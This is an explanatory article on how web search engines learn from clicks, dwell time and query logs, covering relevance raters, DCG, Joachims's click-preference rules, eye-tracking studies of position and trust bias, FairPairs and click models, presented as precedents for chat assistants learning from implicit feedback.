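# Clicks, dwell time and query logs in web search as precedents for learning from implicit feedback

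## What a search log records and how engines began to learn from it

For each query, a web search engine logs the words, the results it returned and the ones the user clicked, and often the times of the clicks and the next query. Since about 2000, engineers have treated these logs as evidence about which results are good, because people click on results that look useful and tend to stay longer on pages that are useful. Researchers call this implicit feedback, meaning evidence of a user's judgement that comes from ordinary behaviour. Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user or a paid rater gives on purpose, such as a score or a thumbs-up.

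Developers of chat assistants face the same choice between explicit ratings and usage logs. They can put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer, but few users press either. Usage logs contain far more data, including much behavior that looks like a judgment of the answer, such as a follow-up question, a rephrased request or an abrupt end to the conversation. Search engineers have spent some twenty-five years finding out how useful such signals are as feedback, in a setting where the signals are much simpler.

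### One entry in a log

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) includes a real search for "support vector machine", a machine learning method, with its ten results and the three clicks that followed. The clock times, returns to the results page and second query in this table are fictional, because the paper's example doesn't include them.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Query "support vector machine"; the engine returns ten results |
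| 10:02:20 | Click on result 1, "Kernel Machines" |
| 10:02:32 | Return to the results page |
| 10:02:41 | Click on result 3, "SVM-Light Support Vector Machine" |
| 10:04:56 | Return to the results page |
| 10:05:10 | Click on result 7, "Lucent Technologies: SVM demo applet" |
| 10:05:28 | Return to the results page |
| 10:05:40 | New query "support vector machine tutorial" |

For the first row, the log holds all ten results in order. Each counts as one impression, which is one showing of one result to one user at a given position. A result's clickthrough rate for a query is its clicks divided by its impressions, counted across everyone who typed that query. According to the logged times, the user spent 12 seconds on result 1, two and a quarter minutes on result 3 and 18 seconds on result 7.

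The log's gaps are harder to notice. The person did not click result 4, a page called "An Introduction to Support Vector Machines", and then (in the fictional continuation) went looking for a tutorial. Perhaps they never noticed the page, or perhaps they already knew it and disliked it. Researchers call looking at a result examination, and a click log does not record it. Results 8, 9 and 10 also got no click, and they may never have been on the screen. The log doesn't record the purpose of the search either. A student with an essay due and an engineer looking for software to download could type the same three words. The 18 seconds on the demo applet could mean that the program failed to load or that it showed the person exactly what they wanted.

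Clicks are easy to record. In Joachims's system, every query got an identification number, and the links on the results page pointed to an intermediate server instead of the pages themselves. When a user clicked a link, that server recorded the query number and the page's address, then forwarded the browser to the page without the user noticing. Returns to the results page are harder to record this way, so researchers who wanted a fuller record have installed software on volunteers' computers.

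### What paid raters supply

The older source of evidence is the relevance judgement, a human rater's grade of how well a document answers a query. Engineers use these grades to compare and train ranking systems, but collecting them is expensive. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, compared sources of labels at Microsoft's Bing. Employees who worked on search metrics were 24% more accurate than typical crowd workers, but each label cost eight times as much and they produced labels at a hundredth of the rate. Training raters is also laborious. Google's instructions to its raters run to more than 170 pages.

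Even careful raters disagree. Thomas and colleagues calculate an agreement score of 0.52 for two groups of trained assessors who graded the same documents, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their earlier label only 52% of the time.

Collecting more labels reduces that kind of noise, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that the raters share. If someone types a company's name to find its home page and the raters don't realise this, the raters will give good grades to informative articles about the company and no special credit to the home page. A thousand more raters from the same pool would do the same. The main argument for watching searchers is that they are the best judges of what met their needs.

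Cost is a somewhat weaker argument than it was. In the Bing comparison, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than the typical crowd worker at a twentieth of the cost, and Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. But Microsoft measured accuracy against about 2.5 million pairs of results ordered by searchers' own ratings, and it used ratings of this kind to choose the model and its instructions. That choice needs care, because when Thomas and colleagues reworded one set of instructions 42 times in a separate test on a standard research collection, the model's agreement with expert assessors ranged from 0.50 to 0.72.

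### Scoring a ranking

To say that one ranking beats another, researchers need to turn a list of grades into a number. The usual one is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, built on two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and a document far down the list is worth less because the user is less likely to reach it. In the form now common in web search, with r(j) for the grade of the result at position j, the score of the top K results is:

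DCG = Σ (2^r(j) − 1) / log₂(1 + j), summed over j = 1, …, K

If three results have grades 3, 0 and 2, in that order, the first contributes (8 − 1)/log₂2 = 7, the second nothing, and the third (4 − 1)/log₂4 = 1.5, so DCG is 8.5. The best possible order (3, 2, 0) scores 8.89. Dividing 8.5 by 8.89 gives the normalised DCG, or NDCG, which is 0.96. A useless result lowers the score much more in first place than in second. With the grades in the order 0, 3, 2, DCG drops to 5.92 and NDCG to 0.67.

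The 2002 formula takes the plain grades, divides each one from rank 2 onward by the logarithm of its rank, and adds up the results. With base 2, the second result gets no discount because log₂2 is 1, so the orders 3, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 2 both score 4.26. The later formula gives them different scores. In both versions, the discount is a guess about attention, and the grades still come from raters.

### From reading time to clicks

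Researchers tried implicit feedback on news readers before they tried it on search users. In *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, Oard and Kim describe a 1994 experiment in which Morita and Shinoda followed eight users of Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, for six weeks. The users spent longer on messages they rated highly. A simulated filter did better when it treated every message read for over 20 seconds as relevant than when it used the messages users had marked as relevant.

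*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) describes a seven-week public trial in which 250 registered volunteers used modified news-reading software that let them rate an article from 1 to 5 with at most one extra keystroke. In busy newsgroups they still rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles. This was partly because they skipped most articles, but they also left many unrated after reading them, and informal comments suggested that people preferred not to think about a score at all. Predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, and far more reading-time data was available.

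According to Joachims, Granka and colleagues in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), Direct Hit was the first commercial web search engine to use clicks. The company supplied rankings to other engines. HotBot, then a popular search site, took a one-year licence in August 1998, according to Internet News' *HotBot Gets A Direct Hit* (1998). A HotBot link contained the query, the page's address, its position in the results and a user identifier, so a single click sent all four.

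Search Engine Watch's *How Direct Hit Works* explains that Direct Hit estimated what share of clicks a result at each position would normally get. Results that beat the estimate tended to rise and those that fell short tended to sink, so five clicks on a result far down the list counted for much more than five on the top one. This was an early correction for what researchers now call position bias, the tendency of users to click higher results more because they see them more. Direct Hit also treated the time between one click and the next as viewing time. This measure was unreliable when someone opened several windows at once or stayed away from HotBot for days, and the company said it dealt with such cases by averaging and dropping extreme values.

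Exactly how it combined these signals is unclear, and Joachims and colleagues call the mechanism unpublished. Gary Culliss, the founder, described several possible methods in a patent, *Method for organizing information*. In one, the engine adds a point to an article's total each time the article matches a query and a point to its score each time a user selects it. The engine then ranks articles by score divided by total, which is close to a clickthrough rate. Other variants weigh the time spent on a page or give extra credit to the last page the user chose. The actual product may have worked differently.

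Before the product launched, Sullivan (1998), in *The Search Engine Report*, asked whether site owners could click their own pages to the top, and how good pages could rise if nobody scrolled down to them. Culliss put the share of users who went past the first three pages of results at about 7%, but said that a single person who found a buried page would be enough to start it moving upward. However, the more weight an engine gives to a rare click far down the list, the fewer clicks a cheat needs. To prevent cheating, Direct Hit relied mainly on the volume of its data and on watching for unusual activity.

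### Clicks as training data

Joachims's 2002 paper gave learning from clicks a published method that others could build on. He began with a reason to distrust click counts. On a small search engine at Carnegie Mellon University, three ranking methods of clearly different quality had drawn clicks at almost the same average position, between 6.0 and 6.3, over roughly 1,400 queries. Users apparently click the most promising of the results they are shown, so a click doesn't show whether the list was good or bad.

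He therefore read clicks as comparisons. A user who scanned from the top and clicked result 3 had already seen result 2 and passed it over. In the "support vector machine" example, this gives five preferences: 3 over 2, and 7 over each of 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 gives none, since there was nothing above it to reject. These preferences depend heavily on the scanning assumption, which eye-tracking studies later tested.

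The learning step turns each pair of query q and document d into a list of numbers, Φ(q, d), such as how many words they share. The ranker multiplies these by a list of weights w and sorts documents by the result. For every preference of document i over document j, training asks that

w·Φ(q, dᵢ) ≥ w·Φ(q, dⱼ) + 1 − ξ

where ξ, which is never negative, measures how far the ranker falls short on that pair. Training then looks for the weights that minimise ½w·w + CΣξ. The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalises broken preferences, and the constant C sets the balance between them. Joachims called the method a ranking support vector machine. It never needs to know whether any document is relevant in an absolute sense.

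Joachims tried the method on Striver, a search site he had built that merged the results of Google and four other engines. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it from the end of October 2001, and by 20 November they had produced 260 queries with at least one click. He trained on those queries, then showed users the learned ranking and a rival ranking mixed into one list. In the comparison with Google, users clicked more of the learned ranking's top results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, while the other 46 were tied or had no clicks. The difference is real but narrow, and the users were a single group with similar interests. The learned ranker also used Google's placement of each page as an input, and being in Google's top ten was among its heaviest positive weights. But the learned ranking also beat a plain merger of the five engines' lists, by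 21 queries to 9, so merging several engines does not explain the whole gain.

In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (2006), Agichtein, Brill and Dumais tested at Microsoft whether data on user behaviour would help a large engine that engineers had already tuned heavily. They used a random sample of 3,000 queries from a major engine's log, for which raters had graded over 83,000 results on a six-point scale. The behaviour data came from volunteers whose software reported more than 12 million interactions over eight weeks. Besides click counts, it included time on the page, the difference between a result's clicks and the number expected at its position, and the overlap between one query and the next.

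They kept the raters' grades as the training target and gave the ranker user behaviour as extra inputs, whereas Joachims had used clicks as the target. They added the behaviour data to two systems, BM25F and RankNet. BM25F is a formula that matches query words to a page's text, title and incoming link text, and also uses some information about links. RankNet is a neural network that in this test already drew on hundreds of features. The table gives the share of queries whose top result the raters had graded "Good" or better.

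| System | Test queries | Without behaviour | With behaviour | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25F | All | 0.503 | 0.620 | 23% |
| BM25F | With click data | 0.525 | 0.687 | 31% |
| RankNet | All | 0.597 | 0.629 | 5% |
| RankNet | With click data | 0.632 | 0.693 | 10% |

The 31% gain in the paper's abstract is the most favourable of the four. It applies to the simpler system, and only to queries that some volunteer had already typed and clicked on, which were fewer than half. For the kind of engine actually in service, the gain across all traffic was about 5%, which is still a lot for a heavily tuned system. BM25F with behavioural features even outperformed RankNet without them, so a few dozen of these features could replace hundreds of others. Clicks alone accounted for part of the gain. Reordering BM25F's results by click count raised its score to 0.577, and adding the other behavioural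 features raised it to 0.620.

Adding behaviour data helped most where the original ranking was poor, and made the scores worse where it was already good. Agichtein and colleagues suspect that many of the searches that got worse were for one particular site, and that the few people who clicked lower down wanted something else. The rankings were scored against raters' grades, so the gains measure closer agreement with raters. Joachims had instead let users decide which ranking was better, but his experiment had only about 20 users.

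*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared rankers trained on clicks with rankers trained on labels from a language model, which can grade millions of results in hours. It used a public dataset and logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The click-trained rankers did better on frequent queries, and the label-trained rankers did better on the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest that popular queries have plenty of results on the right topic, and clicks help to show which of them people find trustworthy or well made, while rare queries have too few clicks to be informative. Training on both clicks and labels, balanced according to query frequency, improved ranking at every level of frequency.

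## What a click says about a search result

Joachims's 2002 method assumes that people read a results page from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested this assumption in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) by tracking the eyes of Cornell University students while they searched Google. Joachims and colleagues described these experiments more fully in 2007.

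All the students got the same ten questions. Five involved finding a particular page, such as the home page of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five involved finding a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students typed whatever queries they liked and gave each answer aloud when they found it. They knew the study was about how people search the web, but not that it was about the results page.

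The researchers recruited 34 undergraduates for the first phase and got usable eye-tracking data from 29. For the second, they recruited 22 and got usable data from 16. In the second phase, a proxy server between the browser and Google altered the results before they reached the screen. Six of the 16 students saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list (usually ten results) reversed. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

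The eye tracker recorded fixations, the pauses of about 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read. A result counted as viewed if at least one fixation landed on or near its abstract, meaning the title, snippet and address on the results page. Five judges who had not been subjects then ranked the abstracts on each page by how likely they seemed to lead to the answer. The judges saw the abstracts in random order and could declare ties. When neither of two judges declared a tie between a pair of abstracts, they agreed on which was better 89.5% of the time.

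### Where the students looked

On average, the students read from the top. They reached the first two results within the second or third fixation, but took much longer to reach the third result. Only the first five or six results fitted on the screen, and those below got much less attention. Once someone had scrolled, though, position seemed to matter less, and results 6 to 10 got fairly equal attention.

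The table gives the share of clicks before which a student had looked at each of the first six results.

| Result viewed | Before a click on result 1 | Before a click on result 3 | Before a click on result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18.2% |

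Students looked at many more results above a click than below it, which is roughly what the 2002 method requires. But they often missed some of the results above. For example, they had looked at result 1 before only a little over half of their clicks on result 5. Some of these apparent misses are eye-tracker errors, since the tracker recorded a look at result 1 before only 90.6% of the clicks on result 1 itself. The figures in the last column may rest on as few as 11 clicks, since they are all multiples of one eleventh.

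### The pull of the top result

Although students viewed results 1 and 2 almost equally often, they clicked result 1 far more. In the second phase, across 85 results pages in normal order, they clicked the top result on 36 pages and the second on 7. Google may usually put the better result first, or people may favour the top result because it is at the top. Joachims and his co-authors suspected what they called trust bias, the tendency to click a highly placed result because the user trusts the engine, even after seeing a better one.

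To separate the two explanations, they sorted the pages by which of the top two abstracts the judges had preferred. "First" and "second" refer to the results' positions as the student saw them.

| Order shown | Judges preferred | Clicked first only | Clicked second only | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
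| Normal | No preference | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Swapped | No preference | 11 | 3 | 0 | 36 |

On pages in normal order where the student clicked exactly one of the two results, the one with the better abstract was clicked 19 times out of 20 when it was in first place and 2 times out of 7 when it was in second. If position had no influence, the two rates should be about the same.

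The swapped condition moves Google's first choice into second place. This controls for the possibility that Google misorders two results only when they are close in quality, in which case the better result might win less often from second place because it was only slightly better. In that condition, the better abstract won 15 times out of 16 when it came first and 7 times out of 17 when it came second. Where the judges had no preference, the top result won 20 of 24 single clicks across the two conditions.

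Quality mattered too. In the swapped condition, the second result got 1 of 16 single clicks when it was the worse of the pair and 7 of 17 when it was the better, though even then the first result got more.

If position made no difference, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.003 for each of the two main comparisons. That probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats every results page as independent and many pages came from the same few students. The data also don't fully support the name "trust bias". In the first phase, students had looked at result 2 before only 57% of their clicks on result 1. Many of those who clicked the top result may never have compared it with the second, so some of the effect in the table could be plain position bias.

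Similar effects appeared outside the laboratory. In *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, Radlinski and Joachims ran a search engine for an online archive of about 350,000 academic articles, whose users did not know about the experiment. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the engine moved it into first or second place. According to a document from the US antitrust case against Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025), link position also biased an early Google signal that compared a link's clicks with its impressions.

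Asking people for their opinion doesn't necessarily remove the effect of position. Bar-Ilan, Keenoy and colleagues (2009), in *Presentation bias is significant in determining user preference for search results*, showed 65 users pairs of lists containing the same ten results, one in the search engine's order and one in an artificial order. Users only slightly preferred the engine's order, and the preference was rarely statistically significant. When they picked the best result in a list, a result's place on the page influenced them more than its snippet's content.

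### The effect of neighbouring results

The students who got the reversed list suspected nothing, but they looked further down the page. The average position of a clicked result was 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal condition. They also clicked less, 0.64 times per query compared with 0.80.

This extra effort did not fully make up for the bad order. Judges ranked the abstracts on each page, with 1 as the most promising, and the results that students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in the normal condition and 2.45 in the reversed one. Joachims and colleagues call this tendency to click worse results in a worse list quality-of-context bias. The shift is modest, about a third of a rank, but it means a click in a poor list is weaker evidence of quality than a click in a good one.

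Other experiments found that people search less successfully when results are badly ranked. *In Google we trust*, an eye-tracking paper by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues that shares most of its authors with the Cornell studies, reports that students examined degraded results more closely but still did less well. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) moved the page people needed to different positions on the first page of results. When it was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially if they were looking for a fact rather than a particular site.

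A result's neighbours can also affect how often people click it, even when its position stays the same. In the academic search engine, placing the fiftieth result directly above another result made people slightly less likely to click the lower one. Radlinski and Joachims suggest that people who meet a very poor result are more likely to give up on the list. *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks* (2023) describes an experiment that kept one item at rank 4 and changed only the items around it. People clicked the item more when it stood out from the rest, though its relevance to the query was the same.

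### Reading clicks as comparisons

It is hard to treat a click as a grade, because a page can get many clicks just by being in first place or by having bad results around it. A search engine can't easily measure how much its users trust it or how good its list was. Economists have a similar problem, because they can't see consumers' likes and dislikes directly. Their theory of revealed preference relies on choices instead. If someone picks one thing when another was available, that is evidence that they value the first more.

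Joachims's 2002 rule, which the later papers call Click > Skip Above, applies this reasoning to search by preferring each clicked result to every unclicked one above it. Suppose an engine shows seven results and the user clicks 1, 3 and 5. If C is the set of clicked positions, the rule infers

rel(i) > rel(j) for every i in C and every j < i that is not in C

where rel is the user's view of a result's relevance. In the example this gives three preferences:

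- Result 3 is better than result 2.
- Result 5 is better than result 2.
- Result 5 is better than result 4.

The click on result 1 again adds nothing. Results 6 and 7 do not appear either, since the user may never have reached them. The rule also can't rank results 1, 3 and 5 against each other.

In the first phase of the Cornell study, 80.8% of the preferences from this rule matched the judges' preferences. Guessing would match 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule produced an average of 1.37 preferences per query, and they cost nothing to collect.

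The rule also remained accurate when the researchers changed the ranking. Its accuracy was 88.0% with the normal order, 79.6% with the top two results swapped and 83.0% with the list reversed, and the differences were within the range of chance. A rule that mostly reflected users' trust in Google's ranking should have done much worse with the list reversed. Click > Skip Above avoids the worst of this bias because it infers a preference only when someone passes over a higher result, which goes against the ranking.

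Joachims and colleagues tested four other rules. The table shows the inferences each rule produces from the seven-result example and how often the rule agreed with the judges. The last column compares the inferences with judgements of the full web pages, on which the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time. For the third rule, the example assumes that the user clicked the results in the order 3, 1, 5.

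| Rule | Preferences in the example | First phase | Reversed list | Against full pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click > Skip Above | 3 over 2; 5 over 2; 5 over 4 | 80.8% | 83.0% | 78.2% |
| Last Click > Skip Above | 5 over 2; 5 over 4 | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.9% |
| Click > Earlier Click | 1 over 3; 5 over 3; 5 over 1 | 67.2% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Click > Skip Previous | 3 over 2; 5 over 4 | 82.3% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
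| Click > No-Click Next | 1 over 2; 3 over 4; 5 over 6 | 84.1% | 70.0% | 67.4% |

Using only the last click helped a little. The discarded preferences, which came from earlier clicks, were only 67.1% accurate in the first phase, perhaps because people know less about their options when they make their first choice.

The rule Click > Earlier Click, which assumes that later clicks land on better results than earlier ones, did badly. On the reversed list it was right only 28.6% of the time, though with a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers suspect that students given a bad list looked around more before clicking, so their first click was already careful. In the second phase, the rule agreed more often with judgments of the full pages (64.3%) than with judgments of the abstracts (46.9%). A promising abstract can draw a first click to a disappointing page, after which the user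 comes back and chooses another.

The highest score in the first phase is misleading. It belongs to Click > No-Click Next, which prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it. This rule can only confirm the order the engine has already chosen, so a ranker that learned from these preferences alone would not learn to change that order. The rule would have scored 62.4% even if every user had blindly clicked the top result. On the reversed list, where agreeing with the displayed order was no help, its accuracy fell to 70.0%.

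### Swapping neighbours at random

Click > Skip Above has the opposite defect. Every preference it produces contradicts the order on the screen, because the clicked result is always below the skipped one. Radlinski and Joachims point out that a ranker could therefore satisfy all of them by reversing the list. An accuracy of 80% does not prevent this, since it covers only the cases where someone skipped a result. Users who click the top result and leave may well approve of the order, but the rule produces no preference from their clicks.

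Their solution, called FairPairs, is to have the engine shuffle its results slightly before showing them:

1. It flips a coin to decide how to pair neighbouring results, either as 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, or as 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on.
2. It swaps the two results in each pair with a probability of one half.
3. When a user clicks the lower result in a pair, it counts this as a vote for that result over the one above.

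No result moves more than one place, so users lose little. Over many searches, each result in a pair appears in the lower position about half the time, so position puts both at about the same disadvantage.

Suppose an engine shows results A and B as a pair 2,000 times, swapping their order so that each is on top 1,000 times. Users click A 120 times when it is below B, and click B 80 times when it is below A. Each of these clicks counts as a vote for the clicked result, so A wins by 120 votes to 80. Click > Skip Above would count the votes in the same way, but without the swaps the engine might have shown A on top every time, and then only B could get votes.

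The method assumes that people respond to how relevant the results are and don't, for example, skip a good page because they already know it. It also assumes that replacing a result with a worse one reduces clicks on that spot more than it reduces clicks on the spot below. Given these assumptions, Radlinski and Joachims prove that the result with more votes is more relevant in expectation. They also prove that a ranker that minimises its errors on such votes will reach the ideal order, if one exists and the engine has collected enough votes on every pair.

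They tried FairPairs on the academic search engine for about three months, during which it received 44,399 queries and recorded 48,976 clicks. They had no relevance judgements for these queries, so they inserted the fiftieth result among the top eight and assumed it was usually worse than its new neighbours. As expected, people were significantly less likely to click the lower result in a pair when it was the inserted one than when it was one of the original top five. Placing a bad result on top also reduced clicks on the one below, but by much less, as the second assumption requires.

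Collecting votes on every pair is harder than it looks from the proof. Swapping neighbours compares results that are already close together, so a good page at rank 200 might never be compared with the pages at the top. The authors suggest that an engine could occasionally insert random documents, but they expect that there are much more efficient ways to explore. The method also doesn't help when a result has a more appealing snippet than its page deserves, because moving the result up or down a place leaves that advantage intact.

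### Captions that attract clicks

Users choose between search results by their captions (titles, snippets and addresses) before seeing the pages. Presentation bias is the effect of a result's appearance on clicks, apart from what its page contains. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) looked for this bias in the logs of Windows Live, then Microsoft's search engine. They collected cases where a result got fewer clicks than the one directly below it, which they call clickthrough inversions. To limit noise, they counted only each user's first click after a query and dropped queries with fewer than ten such clicks.

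Following the Cornell work, they interpreted an inversion as a preference for the lower result strong enough to overcome trust bias. They then compared 355 inversions with grades from assessors who had seen the actual pages. The lower result had the better grade in 119 cases (33.5%), the same grade in 134 (37.7%) and a worse grade in 102 (28.7%).

Leaving out ties, the assessors agreed with the clicks in 54% of cases, far below the 78% for Click > Skip Above when the Cornell judges looked at full pages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a commercial engine usually ranks the better result higher, so 54% may still be more than the order alone would suggest. The Cornell judges also knew exactly which question each student was trying to answer, while a commercial log doesn't record the question behind a query. In some of the 102 cases, the searchers may have been right and the assessors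 may have misunderstood what they wanted.

Clarke and his co-authors then asked whether captions could explain the rest. They compared nearly five thousand inversions with neighbouring pairs in which the upper result had got more clicks, matching the two sets as closely as possible by position and number of clicks. For each caption feature, they took the pairs that differed on it and counted how often the lower caption had the advantage.

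| Advantage of the lower caption | Among inversions | Among ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a snippet, while the upper one has none | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Has more of the query's words in its title | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| Has the query as its address, as in www.query.com | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| Contains the word "official" | 60.2% | 38.2% |
| Contains words that suggest a picture gallery | 59.1% | 48.4% |
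| Has a readable snippet, while the upper one reads like a list | 54.7% | 39.2% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Some other features that had looked promising in a pilot, including the phrase "home page", made no significant difference. The authors were most surprised by the words that went with fewer clicks, including "encyclopedia" and "wikipedia".

Not all of this is necessarily bias. A page whose address matches the query may well be the one the searcher wants, and the word "official" is useful information if it is true. The study did not hold the relevance of the pages constant in this part, so its results don't show whether a feature misled people or helped them. A missing snippet is a clearer case of bias, because the page itself is the same whether or not the engine summarises it.

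*Beyond Position Bias*, a paper that Google researchers Yue, Patel and Roehrig presented at the 2010 World Wide Web Conference, looks for cases where attractive summaries make results seem more relevant than they are. Its abstract reports substantial evidence that clicks favour results with more attractive titles. Greg Linden explains in *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) that the paper measured attractiveness by the bold type in titles and snippets. Search engines bold words that match the query, so an engine's own formatting can affect the clicks it later learns from.

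Linden also highlights the paper's finding that people click the last result on a page much more than one would expect. He attributes this to people often jumping to the bottom instead of reading every line. If so, Click > Skip Above can go badly wrong for these clicks, because a single click on result 10 would produce up to nine preferences, some of them against results the user had never looked at.

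### Later pages and other users

The Cornell subjects were young, well educated and used to searching, and 31 of the 34 in the first phase named Google as their main search engine. People who search less often, or who trust the engine less, might behave differently. The proxy also removed all advertisements, so the subjects saw a plain list of text results that few people would see on a commercial search engine today.

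Some of the behaviour has changed less than the page design. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a later eye-tracking study, revisited Pan and colleagues' question and found that users' trust had weakened but not disappeared. An engine that estimated the strength of trust bias once and kept using the same correction for a decade would therefore have overcorrected.

Where people look has changed more. A 2014 study by the marketing company Mediative, summarised by MarketingProfs, tracked the eyes of 53 people in Canada as they did 43 common tasks on desktop computers. In 2005 the company had found that people's gaze clustered in a "Golden Triangle" at the top left of the page. By 2014 the triangle had almost disappeared and people scanned more vertically. Lower results may therefore have been getting a larger share of attention, so the viewing rates from Cornell can't be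 assumed to hold for newer pages.

On phones, fewer results fit on the screen, so the drop in attention that the Cornell students showed after the fifth or sixth result probably comes earlier. Pictures, maps and answer boxes may also draw the eye past the links in between. Click > Skip Above could then treat results that the user never saw as rejected. A search engine can't track every user's eyes, so it has to use a click model to estimate what people looked at from their clicks.

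## Click models and how they separate attention from relevance

A click model is a probabilistic model of how users come to click some results and not others. It has parameters for things the log doesn't record, such as how likely users are to look at the third result, and researchers fit these parameters to the recorded clicks. Engineers use click models mainly to estimate relevance, but also to simulate users and score new rankings.

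Most click models rest on the examination hypothesis that a user clicks a result if, and only if, they look at its caption and find the result attractive. The models differ mainly in how they explain whether someone looks.

### The position-based model

The simplest answer is that examination depends only on a result's position. In the position-based model,

P(C = 1) = e(k) × a(d)

where C is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not, e(k) is the probability that a user examines the result at position k, and a(d) is the probability that a user who examines document d finds it attractive enough to click. Each document has a separate a(d) for each query. Researchers often call a(d) relevance, so the formula amounts to P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant).

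If half of users look at position 3 and a document there has a clickthrough rate of 20%, its attractiveness a(d) is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If everyone looks at the first result (e(1) = 1), a(d) is the clickthrough rate the document would have in first place.

A simple way to estimate e(k) is to take the average clickthrough rate at each position, much as Direct Hit did in the 1990s. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, explain that this overstates the effect of position. Engines usually put better results higher, so clicks fall off down the page partly because the results get worse. Correcting for position as if it caused the whole drop gives low-ranked results too much credit. Comparing the same document's clicks at different positions is safer, and is possible because engines change their rankings all the time.

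Even with good estimates, the position-based model doesn't account for the other results on the page. Someone who finds everything they need in result 1 has no reason to look at result 2, but in this model the probability that they look at result 2 is the same whatever is in first place.

### The cascade model

Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested four hypotheses about position bias by swapping neighbouring results on a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. They compared the hypotheses with a simple logistic regression. Two hypotheses based only on position fitted the data poorly. One was that some users click the first result indiscriminately, and the other was that attention simply declines with rank. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile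 result, explained the data best. The researchers claim this only for early ranks, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people behave further down the page.

In the cascade model, a user reaches position k only by rejecting everything above it:

P(Cₖ = 1) = a(dₖ) × Π (1 − a(dⱼ)), multiplied over j = 1, …, k − 1

Here dₖ is the document at position k, and Cₖ is 1 if the user clicks it. If three results each have an attractiveness of 0.5, their click probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the model produces position bias without a parameter for position. If a document with an attractiveness of 0.9 replaces the first result, the second result's click probability falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

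Its weakness is that a click always ends the search, so no one can click twice. In a large log from the Russian search engine Yandex, about 23% of sessions had more than one click, according to Borisov, Wardenaar and colleagues (2018), in *A Click Sequence Model for Web Search*. (A session here means one query and the clicks that follow it.)

### The user browsing model

Dupret and Piwowarski, then at Yahoo, allowed for several clicks and for skipped results in *A user browsing model to predict search engine click data* (2008). They kept the product from the position-based model but made examination depend on the last click as well:

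P(Cₖ = 1 | earlier clicks) = e(k, k′) × a(dₖ)

where k′ is the position of the last result above k that the user clicked, or 0 if there was none. A page of ten results needs 55 examination probabilities instead of ten. The idea is that people tend to give up after a long run of unattractive snippets, so a result six places below the last click is less likely to get a look than one directly below it.

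In a passage that Greg Linden quotes in *Modeling how searchers look at search results* (2008), Dupret and Piwowarski report that users almost always look at the result directly after the one they clicked. In the cascade model, nobody does. They also tried a version with several browsing styles, since people might look for a particular site differently from how they research a topic, but it predicted clicks no better. Chapelle and Zhang attribute such differences to the first result, which is usually excellent in searches for a particular site, so few people need to go further.

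The user browsing model can't represent that explanation, because it includes the position of the last click but not what the user found there.

### The dynamic Bayesian network model

Chapelle and Zhang's model adds a hidden event, satisfaction, which can happen only after a click. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which uncertain events depend on which others, and theirs is "dynamic" because the same pattern repeats from each result to the next. The user starts at the first result and then follows these rules:

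- P(Cₖ = 1 | Eₖ = 1) = a(dₖ). A user who examines a result clicks it with a probability equal to its attractiveness.
- P(Sₖ = 1 | Cₖ = 1) = s(dₖ). After the click, the page satisfies the user with probability s(dₖ).
- P(Eₖ₊₁ = 1 | Sₖ = 1) = 0. A satisfied user stops.
- P(Eₖ₊₁ = 1 | Eₖ = 1, Sₖ = 0) = γ. An unsatisfied user goes on to the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up.

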